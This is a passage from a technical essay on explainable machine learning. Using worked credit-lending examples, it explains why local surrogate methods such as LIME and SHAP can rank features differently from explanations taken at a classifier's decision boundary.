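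The attack determines where the pairs land. Khadka and colleagues tested three attacks that use the model's gradient and one, HopSkipJump, that needs only queries. The fastest, FGSM, takes a single step and in its usual form changes every feature by the same amount. To move the bank's applicant to the boundary, it would have to add 0.66 to both features, giving an income of 1.66 and savings of 0.86. The slope for savings is 1.72 there instead of 2. This doesn't change the feature ranking on the bank's boundary, but it might on a boundary where the normal vector turns faster.

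Khadka and colleagues count 300 queries for ABLE with FGSM, against about 5,000 for LIME. The 300 appears to include only one query for each point in the fit and to leave out the gradient calculations and the repeated attempts after a step that is too short. They also suspect that small changes were hard to find for TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that selects features at each step.

### The gradient at xb

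If the classifier is differentiable, an analyst who has xb can skip the sampling and compute the gradient at xb. Wang and colleagues call this a boundary-based saliency map. For the bank, it returns exactly 1 and 2, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a radius.

Many networks have one output per class. The boundary between two classes is then the set of points where their outputs are equal, so its normal vector is the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. Wang and colleagues' definition instead uses the gradient of the original class's output alone, and that gradient need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

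The gradient describes the boundary only at xb. In a network built from linear pieces, the boundary consists of many flat segments, so its direction can change abruptly a short distance away. A fit over a small region averages across those segments. If the gradient and the fit disagree, the boundary is bent or jagged within that region, and the analyst should report the region over which the explanation holds.

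### From coefficients to importance

The coefficients are weights, so the analyst can compare them directly with the slopes of a local surrogate. Some methods multiply them by a distance to obtain something closer to a contribution. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, define the importance of feature i as

|∂f/∂xᵢ at xb × (x0,ᵢ − xb,ᵢ)|

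which is the coefficient times the displacement from xb to x0. The idea comes from approximating the score by a linear function around xb, where the score is zero. Each product is then the feature's share of the score at x0. For the bank's applicant the products are 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for income and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for savings.

Both versions rank savings first because, at the true nearest point of a smooth boundary, the displacement is proportional to the coefficients. Multiplying the two therefore amounts to squaring the coefficients, which keeps the order but widens the gaps between features, here from 2:1 to 4:1. At other boundary points the two versions can conflict. At the crossing with income 1.95 and savings 0.67, the coefficients are 1 and 1.35 but the products are 0.95 and 0.64, so the first version ranks savings first and the second ranks income first. Such a disagreement is another sign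 that the search missed xb. It can also occur by design, because Zhuang and colleagues look for the nearest boundary point in the network's internal representation, which may not be the nearest one in the original features.

The coefficient itself shows whether raising a feature helps or hurts, but multiplying it by the displacement also removes this information. At the true xb, every product has the same sign because each feature moves in whichever direction leads to the boundary.

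LEAFAGE instead defines importance as |wᵢ × x0,ᵢ|, the coefficient times the feature's own value, so it measures a contribution relative to a case with all features at zero. Even with perfect coefficients, the bank's applicant would get 1 for income and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for savings, which reverses the ranking. On standardised data, a feature with an average value would get no importance, however sharply the boundary depends on it. Comparisons between LEAFAGE and other methods should therefore use wᵢ alone.

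The products from the linear approximation total 2.0 for the bank, but the applicant's score is only 1.36 below the threshold, because the slope for savings is lower near x0. Wang and colleagues' second method, boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), corrects this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from xb to x0 before multiplying. The average slope for savings on that line is 1.2, so income gets 0.4 and savings 0.96, which add up to 1.36. They introduced BIG because the nearest boundary segment is only one of many around a case, and the gradients along the line carry information about others. The result depends on the score between x0 and the boundary as well as the boundary's direction.

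### Scores from counterfactuals

Another group of methods takes a counterfactual from any source and measures how much each changed feature contributed. Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, use Shapley values for this and call the result CounterShapley. The features switch from their original to their counterfactual values, so the contributions add up to the difference in score between the counterfactual and x0.

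In their example, a credit applicant needs a higher salary and a higher age, which together raise the score from 0.2 to 0.95. Salary accounts for 53.3% of the rise and age for 46.7%. With K changed features, there are 2^K combinations to score. This takes little computation when a counterfactual changes three or four features, but much more when xb differs from x0 in all of them. A faster greedy version makes the most helpful remaining change at each step. For ten features, it takes 55 evaluations instead of 1,024, but the contribution it assigns to each feature depends on the one order in which it makes the changes.

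For the bank, CounterShapley gives the same 0.4 and 0.96 as BIG if xb is the counterfactual, because income and savings affect the score separately. Meulemeester and colleagues argue that SHAP can't perform this calculation because it starts from an average prediction. That is true of SHAP's usual settings, but Kernel SHAP gives the same numbers with the signs reversed when the counterfactual is its only background case. CounterShapley values are best understood as contributions to a change in the score relative to a well-chosen reference. A different counterfactual for the same case can produce a different ranking.

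A simpler approach is to count boundary crossings, as Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi do with the Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio (BoCSoR) in *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*. They select cases close to the boundary and find a counterfactual for each by stepping along lines to its neighbours of the opposite class. They then restore one feature of the counterfactual at a time to its original value. A feature counts as relevant for a case if restoring it alone brings back the original class, and its importance is how often this happens across all selected cases.

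The count describes the classifier as a whole and is a poor guide to a single prediction. For example, a counterfactual barely past the bank's boundary has income 1.42 and savings 1.04. Restoring either feature to its original value brings back the denial, so the two features tie. If a coarser search stopped at income 1.8 and savings 1.2, restoring income would leave the applicant approved, and only savings would count. The search's step size therefore affects which features appear relevant.

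### Where the fit goes wrong

Even when the search finds xb, other boundary points may be just as close or nearly so. Suppose a bank approves anyone with income above 1.9 or savings above 1.1. The applicant with income 1 and savings 0.2 is 0.9 from both parts of the boundary. A tiny increase in income makes the income part nearer, so the explanation gives income all the importance, while a tiny increase in savings shifts all the importance to savings. To detect this, an analyst can shift x0 slightly or rerun a random search and see whether xb jumps. DBA-TAB's bisections already produce a list of crossings, so the analyst can check it for others within, say, 10% of the shortest distance without a new search. If these crossings lie in different directions from x0, the explanation should report each route to a different decision with its own feature ranking.

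The radius of the sampling ball can be too small or too large. LocalSurrogate's xb is the first random point with a different class, which is slightly past the boundary. If the radius is smaller than the distance from xb to the boundary, every sample has the same class and there is nothing to fit. The share of samples in each class, which should be near one half, shows whether this has happened. A ball that is too large covers parts of the boundary that face in other directions, and the fit averages them. This lowers fidelity, measured here as the share of samples that the linear classifier puts in the same class as the original model. Khadka and colleagues instead measured fidelity as R² around x0, and found that it fell from 0.908 to 0.890 as ABLE's radius grew from 0.2 to 1.0 with 150 neighbours.

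A surrogate can have high fidelity and still have unstable coefficients. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) checks stability more directly for surrogates in two dimensions. It fits logistic regressions in neighbourhoods of different radii, repeats the fits on resampled data, and plots how much the coefficients vary. The same plot works around xb. A ranking is best supported when it stays the same over a range of radii.

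Tree-based models need a wide radius. Each split uses one feature, so the boundary is made of flat faces, like a staircase, and the true normal vector on each face gives all the importance to one feature. But xb is often a corner. If a random forest approximated the bank's curved classifier in steps of 0.1 in savings, the corners of the approved region would point towards the denied applicant, and the nearest boundary point would be one of them. In a small ball around a corner, only a quarter of the samples are approved, and a linear fit gives income and savings equal weight. The ratio of 1 to 2 appears only when the ball spans several steps. An explanation that gives weight to only one feature, or nearly identical weights to several, is therefore a reason to try a larger radius. DBA-TAB's fidelity was 81% for a random forest and 82% for a set of boosted one-split trees, but it was also 80%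 for one of the neural networks, so these figures alone don't show how much the steps matter.

Finally, xb may lie where there are no data. For an applicant with income 1 and no savings, the nearest boundary points are at income 1.5 with savings of 0.95 or −0.95, because the formula contains savings². A search in all directions is equally likely to find either point, even though savings can't be negative. At the negative point, the coefficient for savings is −1.9, which wrongly implies that more savings count against approval. Limits on each feature's range prevent this mistake, but they don't exclude unrealistic combinations of values. Unordered categories cause a related problem, because a point halfway between two marital statuses doesn't correspond to any real applicant.

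DBA-TAB reduces the risk by drawing lines to real cases, although a straight line between two real cases can still cross an empty region. Alfeo and colleagues set plausibility aside because they use their counterfactuals only to probe the classifier's sensitivity and never show them to users. This is reasonable for debugging a model, since the boundary exists even where there are no real cases, but it is less convincing for a person who wants to know what would have changed the decision about them. To check whether xb lies in an empty region, one can compare its distance to the nearest training case with the usual distance between neighbouring cases. If xb's distance is much larger, the direction of the boundary there reflects how the model extrapolates, and a different model trained on the same data could easily rank the features differently.

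## Why the two rankings differ

The two explanations may rank features differently only because they use different units, outputs, classes, binning, background data or random seeds. These causes are the easiest to rule out, so they come first.

### Units

The boundary x1 + 2x2 = 2 has normal vector (1, 2), so x2 ranks first. If someone records x1 in units ten times larger, every value of x1 shrinks to a tenth, the same boundary becomes 10x1 + 2x2 = 2, and the normal vector becomes (10, 2). Now x1 ranks first, although the classifier gives every case the same label as before.

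The slopes of the score change in the same way, so the two explanations remain comparable as long as both use the same units, but often they don't. Patel points out that with binning off, LIME's software reports slopes per standard deviation of the training data. A normal vector computed from the raw columns is per original unit. Multiplying each number in the normal vector by that feature's standard deviation converts it to LIME's units.

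Changing the units also changes which boundary point is nearest, because the distance adds up differences across features. For a case at (0, 0), the nearest point on this boundary is (0.4, 0.8) in the original units. After the change, the nearest point is the one that was at (1.92, 0.04) in the original units. This causes no further problem on a straight boundary, but on a curved one the analyst would take the normal vector from a different part of the boundary. The analyst should choose the units before searching for xb.

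Rescaling a feature can't change the sign of its weight at a given point, so a change of units alone can reverse the sign only by moving xb to a part of the boundary with a different orientation.

### Output and class

Switching from log-odds to probabilities leaves the ranking from a tightly fitted surrogate unchanged, but it can change the rankings from wide surrogates and Shapley values. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived Shapley values for three outputs of one linear model: the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. They found that the sign of a feature's Shapley value and which feature matters most can both depend on the output being explained.

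The formulas assume two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose both have a weight of 1 in the log-odds, their standard deviations are 2 and 1, and the average case has log-odds of 1. If a case's first feature is 0.1 below average and its second is average, the first feature contributes −0.1 to the log-odds but about +5 percentage points to the probability.

This happens because a Shapley value for the probability also reflects how much uncertainty a feature removes. A case with average feature values has a probability of 73%, but the average probability over all cases is about 64%, because probabilities flatten out near one, so cases above average raise the mean less than cases below average lower it. Fixing the first feature close to its average removes most of the spread between cases, which raises the expected probability even though the feature's value is slightly unfavourable.

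Such differences can remain after averaging over many cases. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), summary plots of a model's explanations rank the important features differently for log-odds than for probabilities.

The two methods may also be explaining different classes. Explaining "deny" instead of "approve" flips every sign but leaves the order unchanged, so if all the signs are opposite, this is probably the cause. With three or more classes, the mismatch is harder to spot because the normal vector describes the difference between two classes' outputs, while a surrogate usually describes the output of one. A feature that raises both outputs equally gets a large weight in the surrogate and zero weight in the normal vector. Fitting the surrogate to the difference between the same two outputs removes the mismatch.

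### Binning

Data pipelines often sort a feature's values into bins before they reach the classifier. Patel tested the effect of binning age, using the Adult dataset of US census records from 1994 and a random forest of 200 trees that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins, and ran Kernel SHAP and LIME on the same 120 predictions in every condition. Patel also reran both methods on the unbinned data with new random seeds, to measure how much the numbers vary with the seed alone.

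Binning age changed Kernel SHAP's value for age by 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning the method did. LIME's value changed by more than its own noise in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. The top three features were typically the same in every condition. In the coarsest condition, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people under Kernel SHAP and 62% under LIME. Binning one feature is therefore unlikely to reverse the order at the top of the ranking, though it may reorder features further down. The study covers only one feature, one dataset and one forest.

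Some of this movement was real, because binning changes the input the forest scores. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, explaining the forest with a binning step in front of it is the same as rounding the ages in the case and the background data and then explaining the original forest. With three bins of roughly equal counts, the forest scores everyone from 44 to 90 as a 67-year-old. But the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% kept the same class but had a large change in Kernel SHAP's figure for age. LIME's usual quality measure, R², did not reveal the movement either, as its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout.

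Binning also affects boundary explanations. If the model receives 67 as the age of everyone from 44 to 90, changing age within that range cannot alter the decision, and the boundary can cross the age axis only at the edge of a bin. The distance to the boundary then depends partly on where the bin edges are.

### Background data and random seeds

Changing the background data can change the signs of feature attributions as well as their rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work on Integrated Gradients in which switching the reference from zeros to the average input could reverse the sign for most features.

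To check whether random seeds cause the difference, an analyst can repeat each explanation about twenty times and count how often the two features appear in the same order. In Patel's reruns on unchanged data, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. With twelve features, a correlation of 0.944 can mean that several pairs of adjacent features swapped places.

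*OptiLIME* (2020) confirms experimentally that LIME's coefficients vary more between runs as its kernel narrows, so a narrow surrogate needs more samples to keep the feature ranking stable.

### When a disagreement counts

Sarpong and Commey set out a short protocol for investigating disagreements:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their reference points and how they fill in missing features.
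3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first three steps.

They also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an explanation, which includes the output, the feature definitions, the reference data, the sampling design, the random seeds, and at least one measure of faithfulness or stability of each kind. Their survey mostly leaves out counterfactual explanations, so an analyst who reports a boundary explanation should also report the distance measure, the location of xb and the sampling radius.

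The principle behind the protocol is stricter. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path, a sampling distribution and a definition of a missing feature. Otherwise, it reflects the analyst's choices. This is a useful warning about comparing a gradient with a Shapley value, for example, but it is too strict for comparing a slope at x0 with a normal vector at xb, because the difference between those two depends on the classifier even though they never share all these choices. If an analyst has computed both accurately, for the same output and in the same units, a reversal in their feature rankings shows that the gradient changes direction between the two points.

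### A reversal worked out by hand

The following classifier shows how large this effect can be. Its log-odds score is

f = (x1 + 2x2 − 2) × exp(3x1)

and it assigns the positive class when the score exceeds zero. The explained point x0 is (0, 0), where the score is −2 and the probability of the positive class is 12%. The slopes at x0 are

∂f/∂x1 = [1 + 3(x1 + 2x2 − 2)] × exp(3x1) = 1 − 6 = −5

∂f/∂x2 = 2 × exp(3x1) = 2

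A surrogate fitted tightly around x0 therefore gives x1 a weight of −5 and x2 a weight of 2, so x1 ranks first and counts against the positive class.

The exponential factor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the score, and every decision matches that of the linear rule x1 + 2x2 − 2. The boundary is the straight line from the discussion of units, with normal vector (1, 2). By this vector, x2 ranks first and increasing x1 favours the positive class, so both the ranking and the sign for x1 reverse.

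Both signs of x1 are correct. With x2 at 0, raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 cuts the probability from 12% to 0.1%, but it also brings the case closer to the boundary, which it can now cross at an x2 of 0.75 instead of 1. Lowering x1 to −1 raises the probability to 46%, but the case then needs an x2 of 1.5 to cross. A straight line from x0 in the direction (−5, 2) never reaches the boundary.

Whether the two rankings differ depends on the units of the features, even when both explanations use the same units. The weight of x1 is 2.5 times that of x2 in the surrogate and half that of x2 in the normal vector. Recording x1 in units c times larger multiplies both ratios by c, so the rankings differ only when c is between 0.4 and 2. If c is 10, for example, both explanations rank x1 first. The sign reversal remains at any scale, so it is stronger evidence than the ranking reversal that the classifier behaves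 differently at the two points.

### Shapley values for the same case

Kernel SHAP is a surrogate method, but here its results can match the boundary explanation. Suppose the baseline is the point (1, 1), which is in the positive class. With two features, computing the exact Shapley values requires only four probabilities.

| x1 | x2 | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) | 20.1 | 1.00 |
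| 0 (x0) | 1 (baseline) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (baseline) | 0 (x0) | −20.1 | 0.00 |
| 0 (x0) | 0 (x0) | −2 | 0.12 |

Averaging over the two orders in which the features can switch from the baseline to x0 gives

φ1 = ½ × [(0.50 − 1.00) + (0.12 − 0.00)] = −0.19

φ2 = ½ × [(0.00 − 1.00) + (0.12 − 0.50)] = −0.69

Both features are one unit lower at x0 than at the baseline, so the contributions per unit are 0.19 for x1 and 0.69 for x2. These contributions have the same order and signs as the components of the normal vector.

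This agreement depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (−1, 0.5), which is in the negative class like x0, the contributions are −0.27 for x1 and −0.08 for x2. Per unit of change in each feature, they are −0.27 and 0.16, which match the order and signs of the slopes at x0. An analyst shouldn't treat Kernel SHAP as independent evidence for either explanation, since a different baseline can change which one it supports.

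The choice of output matters here too. With (1, 1) as the baseline and the decision as the output (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the two features tie at −0.5 because the point (0, 1) lies exactly on the boundary. Raising the baseline's x2 even slightly assigns the whole difference to x2 and none to x1. Kumar and Chandran warn of similar jumps when the case being explained crosses the boundary.

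### The slope turns before the boundary

The score in this example is a linear rule L = x1 + 2x2 − 2 multiplied by a positive factor h = exp(3x1). The gradient of such a product has two parts:

gradient of f = h × (gradient of L) + L × (gradient of h)

The term with the gradient of L is perpendicular to the boundary, and the other term describes how the classifier's confidence changes. On the boundary, L is zero, so the confidence term vanishes and the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. At x0, L is −2, and the two terms add up to (1, 2) − 2 × (3, 0) = (−5, 2).

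Raising x1 makes this classifier more confident in whichever class it already predicts. In lending, length of credit history could plausibly have this effect, since a longer record makes a bad borrower look riskier and a good borrower look safer. Such a feature can dominate the score's slope but have little effect on where the boundary lies.

A factor less steep than exp(3x1) can also change the ranking. With exp(k × x1), the slopes at x0 are 1 − 2k for x1 and 2 for x2. The slope for x1 becomes negative once k exceeds 0.5, and x1 outranks x2 once k exceeds 1.5, while every decision stays the same. With exp(a × x1 + b × x2), the slopes are 1 − 2a and 2 − 2b, so a and b can be chosen to give any pair of slopes. We therefore can't learn anything about a classifier's slopes at a point away from the boundary from its decisions, even if we know all of them.

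On the straight line from x0 to xb, x1 stops being the top-ranked feature at the halfway point, and its slope changes sign five-sixths of the way along. An analyst can look for the same pattern in a real classifier by computing the gradient at about ten points between x0 and xb and noting where the feature order or a sign changes. If the classifier has no gradient, the analyst can fit small surrogates at those points instead.

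In a neural network built from linear pieces, the gradient is constant within each piece's region of inputs and changes abruptly between regions. Wang and colleagues explain that if the nearest stretch of decision boundary lies outside the region containing x0, the gradient at x0 may be perpendicular only to an imaginary extension of some other stretch. In that case, the gradient doesn't describe a boundary that x0 could actually reach.

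### The surrogate covers too much ground

A wider surrogate averages the score's slopes over a larger area, which can create or remove a reversal. Suppose an analyst draws samples around x0 = (0, 0) from a normal distribution with standard deviation s in each feature, then fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds score, weighting all samples equally. As the number of samples grows, the ratio of the x1 coefficient to the x2 coefficient approaches (9s² − 5)/2.

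| Standard deviation of samples | Coefficient of x1, when that of x2 is 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | −5 | x1 |
| 0.5 | −2.75 | x1 |
| 0.7 | −0.59 | x2 |
| 0.82 | 1.05 | x2 |
| 1.0 | 4 | x1 |

At a standard deviation of about 0.82, the surrogate almost exactly reproduces the normal vector. But an analyst who doesn't already know the boundary has no reason to choose that width. A slightly larger one reverses the ranking again, now with a positive sign for x1. Agreement at a single width is therefore weak evidence that the two explanations describe the same behaviour.

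If the samples cover more than one stretch of boundary, the effects of those stretches can also cancel. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with an example where only one feature matters and the positive class lies between two regions of the negative class. LIME's weight for that feature was stable across kernel widths for a point well inside the negative class, but differed substantially between narrow and wide kernels for points near the boundary.

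For example, suppose the positive class covers values of x from −1 to 1, and the explained point is at −1.2. A surrogate is fitted to the decision (0 or 1) on samples centred on that point. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the samples reach only the near edge, and x gets a coefficient of 0.74. With a standard deviation of 2, they also cover the far edge, where raising x leads out of the positive class, and the coefficient falls to 0.09. Another feature that adds a steady 0.2 per unit therefore moves from second place to first. Centring the samples on an average case at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, makes the coefficient of x negative, at −0.22.

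The same paper proposes LINEX, a method that looks for weights that hold across several neighbourhoods. Near a boundary, it gives x a smaller weight by design, because the score changes quickly there. This makes the explanation steadier, but it gives less importance to x just where a small change in x could alter the decision.

### Globally strong features hide local ones

Laugel and colleagues distinguish global features, which influence predictions across the whole dataset, from local features, which matter only in a small area. In a decision tree, global features appear in the splits near the root, while features that appear only near the leaves are local. They argue that LIME's wide sampling tends to hide the local features.

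Suppose a bank approves everyone with an income above 1.5 and, under a hardship scheme, anyone with an income below 0.5 and savings above 1. It denies an applicant with income 0.3 and savings 0.8. The nearest point on the decision boundary has the same income but savings of 1, so the boundary explanation gives savings all the importance.

Suppose past applicants average 1.2 in both features, with a standard deviation of 1, and LIME uses its wide default sampling without bins. If the table has only these two columns, LIME's coefficients are 0.19 for savings and 0.08 for income, which gives the same ranking as the boundary explanation. Adding eighteen columns that the classifier ignores changes the coefficients to 0.11 for savings and 0.19 for income. This reverses LIME's ranking, even though the classifier and the applicant's income and savings have not changed.

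The extra columns widen LIME's default kernel, so the weighted samples are centred near the average applicant, who earns too much for the hardship scheme. Samples drawn around this applicant with a standard deviation of 0.3 give coefficients of 0.80 for savings and −0.27 for income. The negative sign is correct for that area, because applicants with incomes above 0.5 don't qualify for the scheme.

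A narrower neighbourhood is therefore worth trying before concluding that the score and the boundary really conflict. This doesn't always work. On the half-moons data, Laugel and colleagues found that a narrower kernel only partly aligned LIME's fitted line with the nearby boundary. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) also notes that no widely accepted criterion exists for setting the kernel width. In that paper's simulations, smaller widths more clearly recovered a pattern that the researchers had built into the data, but on real data nobody knows the pattern in advance.

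### Features that act together

*GRANITE* illustrates how correlated features and interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another, cause methods such as SHAP to give conflicting explanations. Its example is the model 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A method that averages over x2 gives x1 no effect, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that fixes x2 at its value in the case being explained gives x1 an effect of 3x1x2, which could rank x1 first.

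Correlation matters because methods have to fill in values for the features they remove. In the example, x4 tends to be high when x3 is high. A method that draws the missing x3 from cases with a similar x4 gives x4 credit for part of x3's effect, while a method that draws x3 independently of x4 doesn't. Sarpong and Commey report a theoretical result that, for some models with perfectly correlated features, the Shapley values computed in these two ways can differ by an arbitrary factor.

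*GRANITE* reduces such disagreements by dividing the cases into regions. In the example, separating cases with x2 = 1 from those with x2 = −1 makes both methods give the same effect of x1 within each region. *GRANITE* tests this on hourly bike rentals with three types of model. A single split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the pair of methods, and three levels of splits left 2% to 16%. The approach works best when effects change abruptly. Smoothly changing effects may require so many regions that the result is hard to read.

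Regional splits are a reasonable remedy when two versions of SHAP conflict, but they don't resolve the conflict between a surrogate and a boundary explanation. *GRANITE* covers methods that remove features and measure what changes, and a normal vector isn't computed that way. Removing interactions also wouldn't be enough, because the bank's curved classifier, income + savings² − 2.4, has none and its two explanations still rank the features in opposite order.

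### When the gap closes

Wang and colleagues expected the gradient at x0 to lie closer to the normal vector in robust networks, which are trained to withstand small changes to the input. They tested this on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 small CIFAR-10 images by measuring the distance between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find.

Robust training reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 from 59.9 to 1.23, a larger fall than on ImageNet. The gap also varied with the type of robust training. The ImageNet network with a gap of 0.41 was trained against changes of limited total size. Two networks trained against changes limited in how much they could alter any single pixel had gaps of 2.25 and 1.61.

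These figures probably overstate how much the directions converged. Robust training also tends to make the score less steep, which shortens both gradients, and two short vectors are closer together than two long ones at the same angle. The angle between the gradients, or the correlation between their feature rankings, would better indicate whether reversals become less common.

Wang and colleagues also consider smoothing, which averages a network's output over random noise added to the input. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that the upper bound on the gap is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the smoothed network, and they recommend it when searching for the exact boundary would take too much computation.

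The recommendation doesn't apply to every classifier. In the worked example, averaging the gradient over normally distributed noise gives the same ratios as the wide surrogate in the table above, so increasing the smoothing first removes the reversal and then brings it back. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the exponential score isn't the kind of network it covers. Wang and colleagues also limit their analysis to gradient-based explanations and say it doesn't directly describe methods that perturb the input, such as LIME.

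For a tabular classifier, an analyst can check whether the two explanations converge by explaining cases progressively closer to the boundary. If the score is smooth, the slope at x0 and the normal vector must approach the same direction as the distance shrinks to zero. Ranking reversals that disappear along the way suggest that the slope changes direction between x0 and the boundary. If reversals persist in cases almost on the boundary, the likelier causes are a mismatched setting, a surrogate that is too wide, or a boundary so jagged that its direction changes over very short distances.

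## Choosing between the score and the decision

If the rankings are still reversed after the analyst has checked units, settings and sampling, both explanations are accurate but describe different targets. The methods offer little help in choosing between them. Poyiadzi and colleagues complain that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. In a case they took from the Adult census data, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave conflicting explanations at their default settings, and a practitioner would have had no guidance on which one to use.

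The complaint is slightly overstated. LIME minimises an explicit formula and Kernel SHAP estimates a precisely defined quantity, so both have a mathematical objective. But neither method links that objective to a question somebody wants answered, so the analyst has to supply the link.

### Three reasons to explain the decision

Vlassopoulos and colleagues hold that explanations of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary. They give three reasons.

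Scores are often uncalibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% turn out to be positive. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that models are usually trained to predict the correct class, so their probabilities may not match how often cases are actually positive.

This is a weaker reason than it looks. If a classifier is overconfident everywhere, an analyst can correct it by mapping each score to a more realistic one. This correction, like switching from log-odds to probabilities, doesn't change how a tightly fitted surrogate ranks the features. Errors that vary with the features are a harder problem. In the worked example, the factor exp(3x1) changed the slopes without changing any decision, so training that rewarded only correct classes would not favor either version of the score. But many common classifiers, including logistic regression and most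 neural networks, learn from a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

An analyst can test this by sorting past cases into low, middle and high groups on the disputed feature, then comparing the average predicted probability in each group with the share of positive cases. If the two match, the score's response to that feature reflects real differences in risk, at least on average. If they don't, readers shouldn't take the score as a probability. Decisions may also be worse, because a score that is wrong near the threshold puts the boundary in the wrong place.

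Another reason to explain the decision is that people have to live with it. Vlassopoulos and colleagues imagine someone who has been refused a mortgage. This person may not care what would have lowered their score, the estimated probability of default, from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision. This argument is convincing when the bank uses the score only to approve or refuse applications. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, the score affects the customer too.

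The remaining reason, which they credit to Laugel and colleagues, is that a score can average the influence of several nearby pieces of the boundary and represent none of them accurately. A smooth score fitted to the rule of the bank that approves anyone with income above 1.9 or savings above 1.1 would rise with both features, so for the applicant with income 1 and savings 0.2 its slopes would point diagonally. The applicant would have to move 1.27 units in that direction to be approved, compared with 0.9 when raising either feature alone. The score therefore doesn't show that there are two separate routes, and neither does a boundary explanation taken at a single point, unless it lists both.

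### Importance weights and what they leave out

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue more broadly against using importance weights to explain decisions. They instead propose counterfactual explanations, each defined as a set of features that changes the decision when its values are replaced and contains no smaller set that would do the same.

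In their first example, a case has three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. The score is

A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3

which comes to 22. With zeros as the reference, the Shapley values are 6 for A1, 6 for A2 and 10 for A3. Yet A3 can't affect the decision. It adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those is already enough to reach the threshold. The feature with the largest weight for the score has no influence on what the system does.

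Computing the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which removes this error. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that feature weights can mislead even when computed for the decision. Under the rule above, both A1 and A2 have to change before the decision does. If the score is A1 × A2, changing either one is enough, but the Shapley values for the decision are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In a third example, changing A3 alone reverses the decision, but its Shapley value is zero because its effects cancel when averaged over feature orderings.

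They found the same problem in real loan records from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of 71,938 loans and simulated a bank that refuses anyone whose probability of default exceeds 23%. For one refused applicant, they treated only the loan amount and annual income as changeable. SHAP, applied to the decision, gave each a weight of 0.5, and improving either one to the average would have secured approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed at 0.5.

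This criticism applies to boundary explanations too, because a normal vector is also a list with one number per feature. A logistic regression has parallel boundaries at all thresholds, so the stricter policy wouldn't have changed the direction of its normal vector either, only the applicant's distance to the boundary. Under the bank's linear classifier, the applicant with a score of −2 needs 1 more unit of income or 2 more of savings. If the bank raises its threshold from 0 to 1, the same applicant needs 1.5 or 3, although the weights are still two to one. An analyst who reports a boundary explanation should therefore give the distance and the single-feature changes that would be enough, as well as the ranking.

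### The logical case against SHAP

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have used formal logic to criticize SHAP. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. Otherwise, the feature is irrelevant.

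*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four binary features. Its decision tree outputs class 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and class 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the class is 0. Fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees that class, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet the first feature has the largest exact Shapley value, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

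In SHAP's defense, the first feature does matter to this classifier. While it is 0, changing any one of the other three switches the class, but if it were 1, changing them would have no effect. Fixing it at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and SHAP's score correctly reflects that effect. But the ranking puts the wrong feature first for someone who wants to know what would have changed this decision.

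Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for about 10% of inputs across all the functions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for only 0.16% of inputs. The problem therefore isn't confined to one contrived tree, but these percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in practice, because the study counted every function equally, regardless of how likely training is to produce it.

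These examples explain classes, so one might hope that explaining a score avoids the problem. It doesn't. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review a model with two features and these outputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (explained case) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Changing x1 alters the output for the explained case, and changing x2 alone doesn't. If all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are

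φ1 = ½ × [(1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25)] = 0

φ2 = ½ × [(1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

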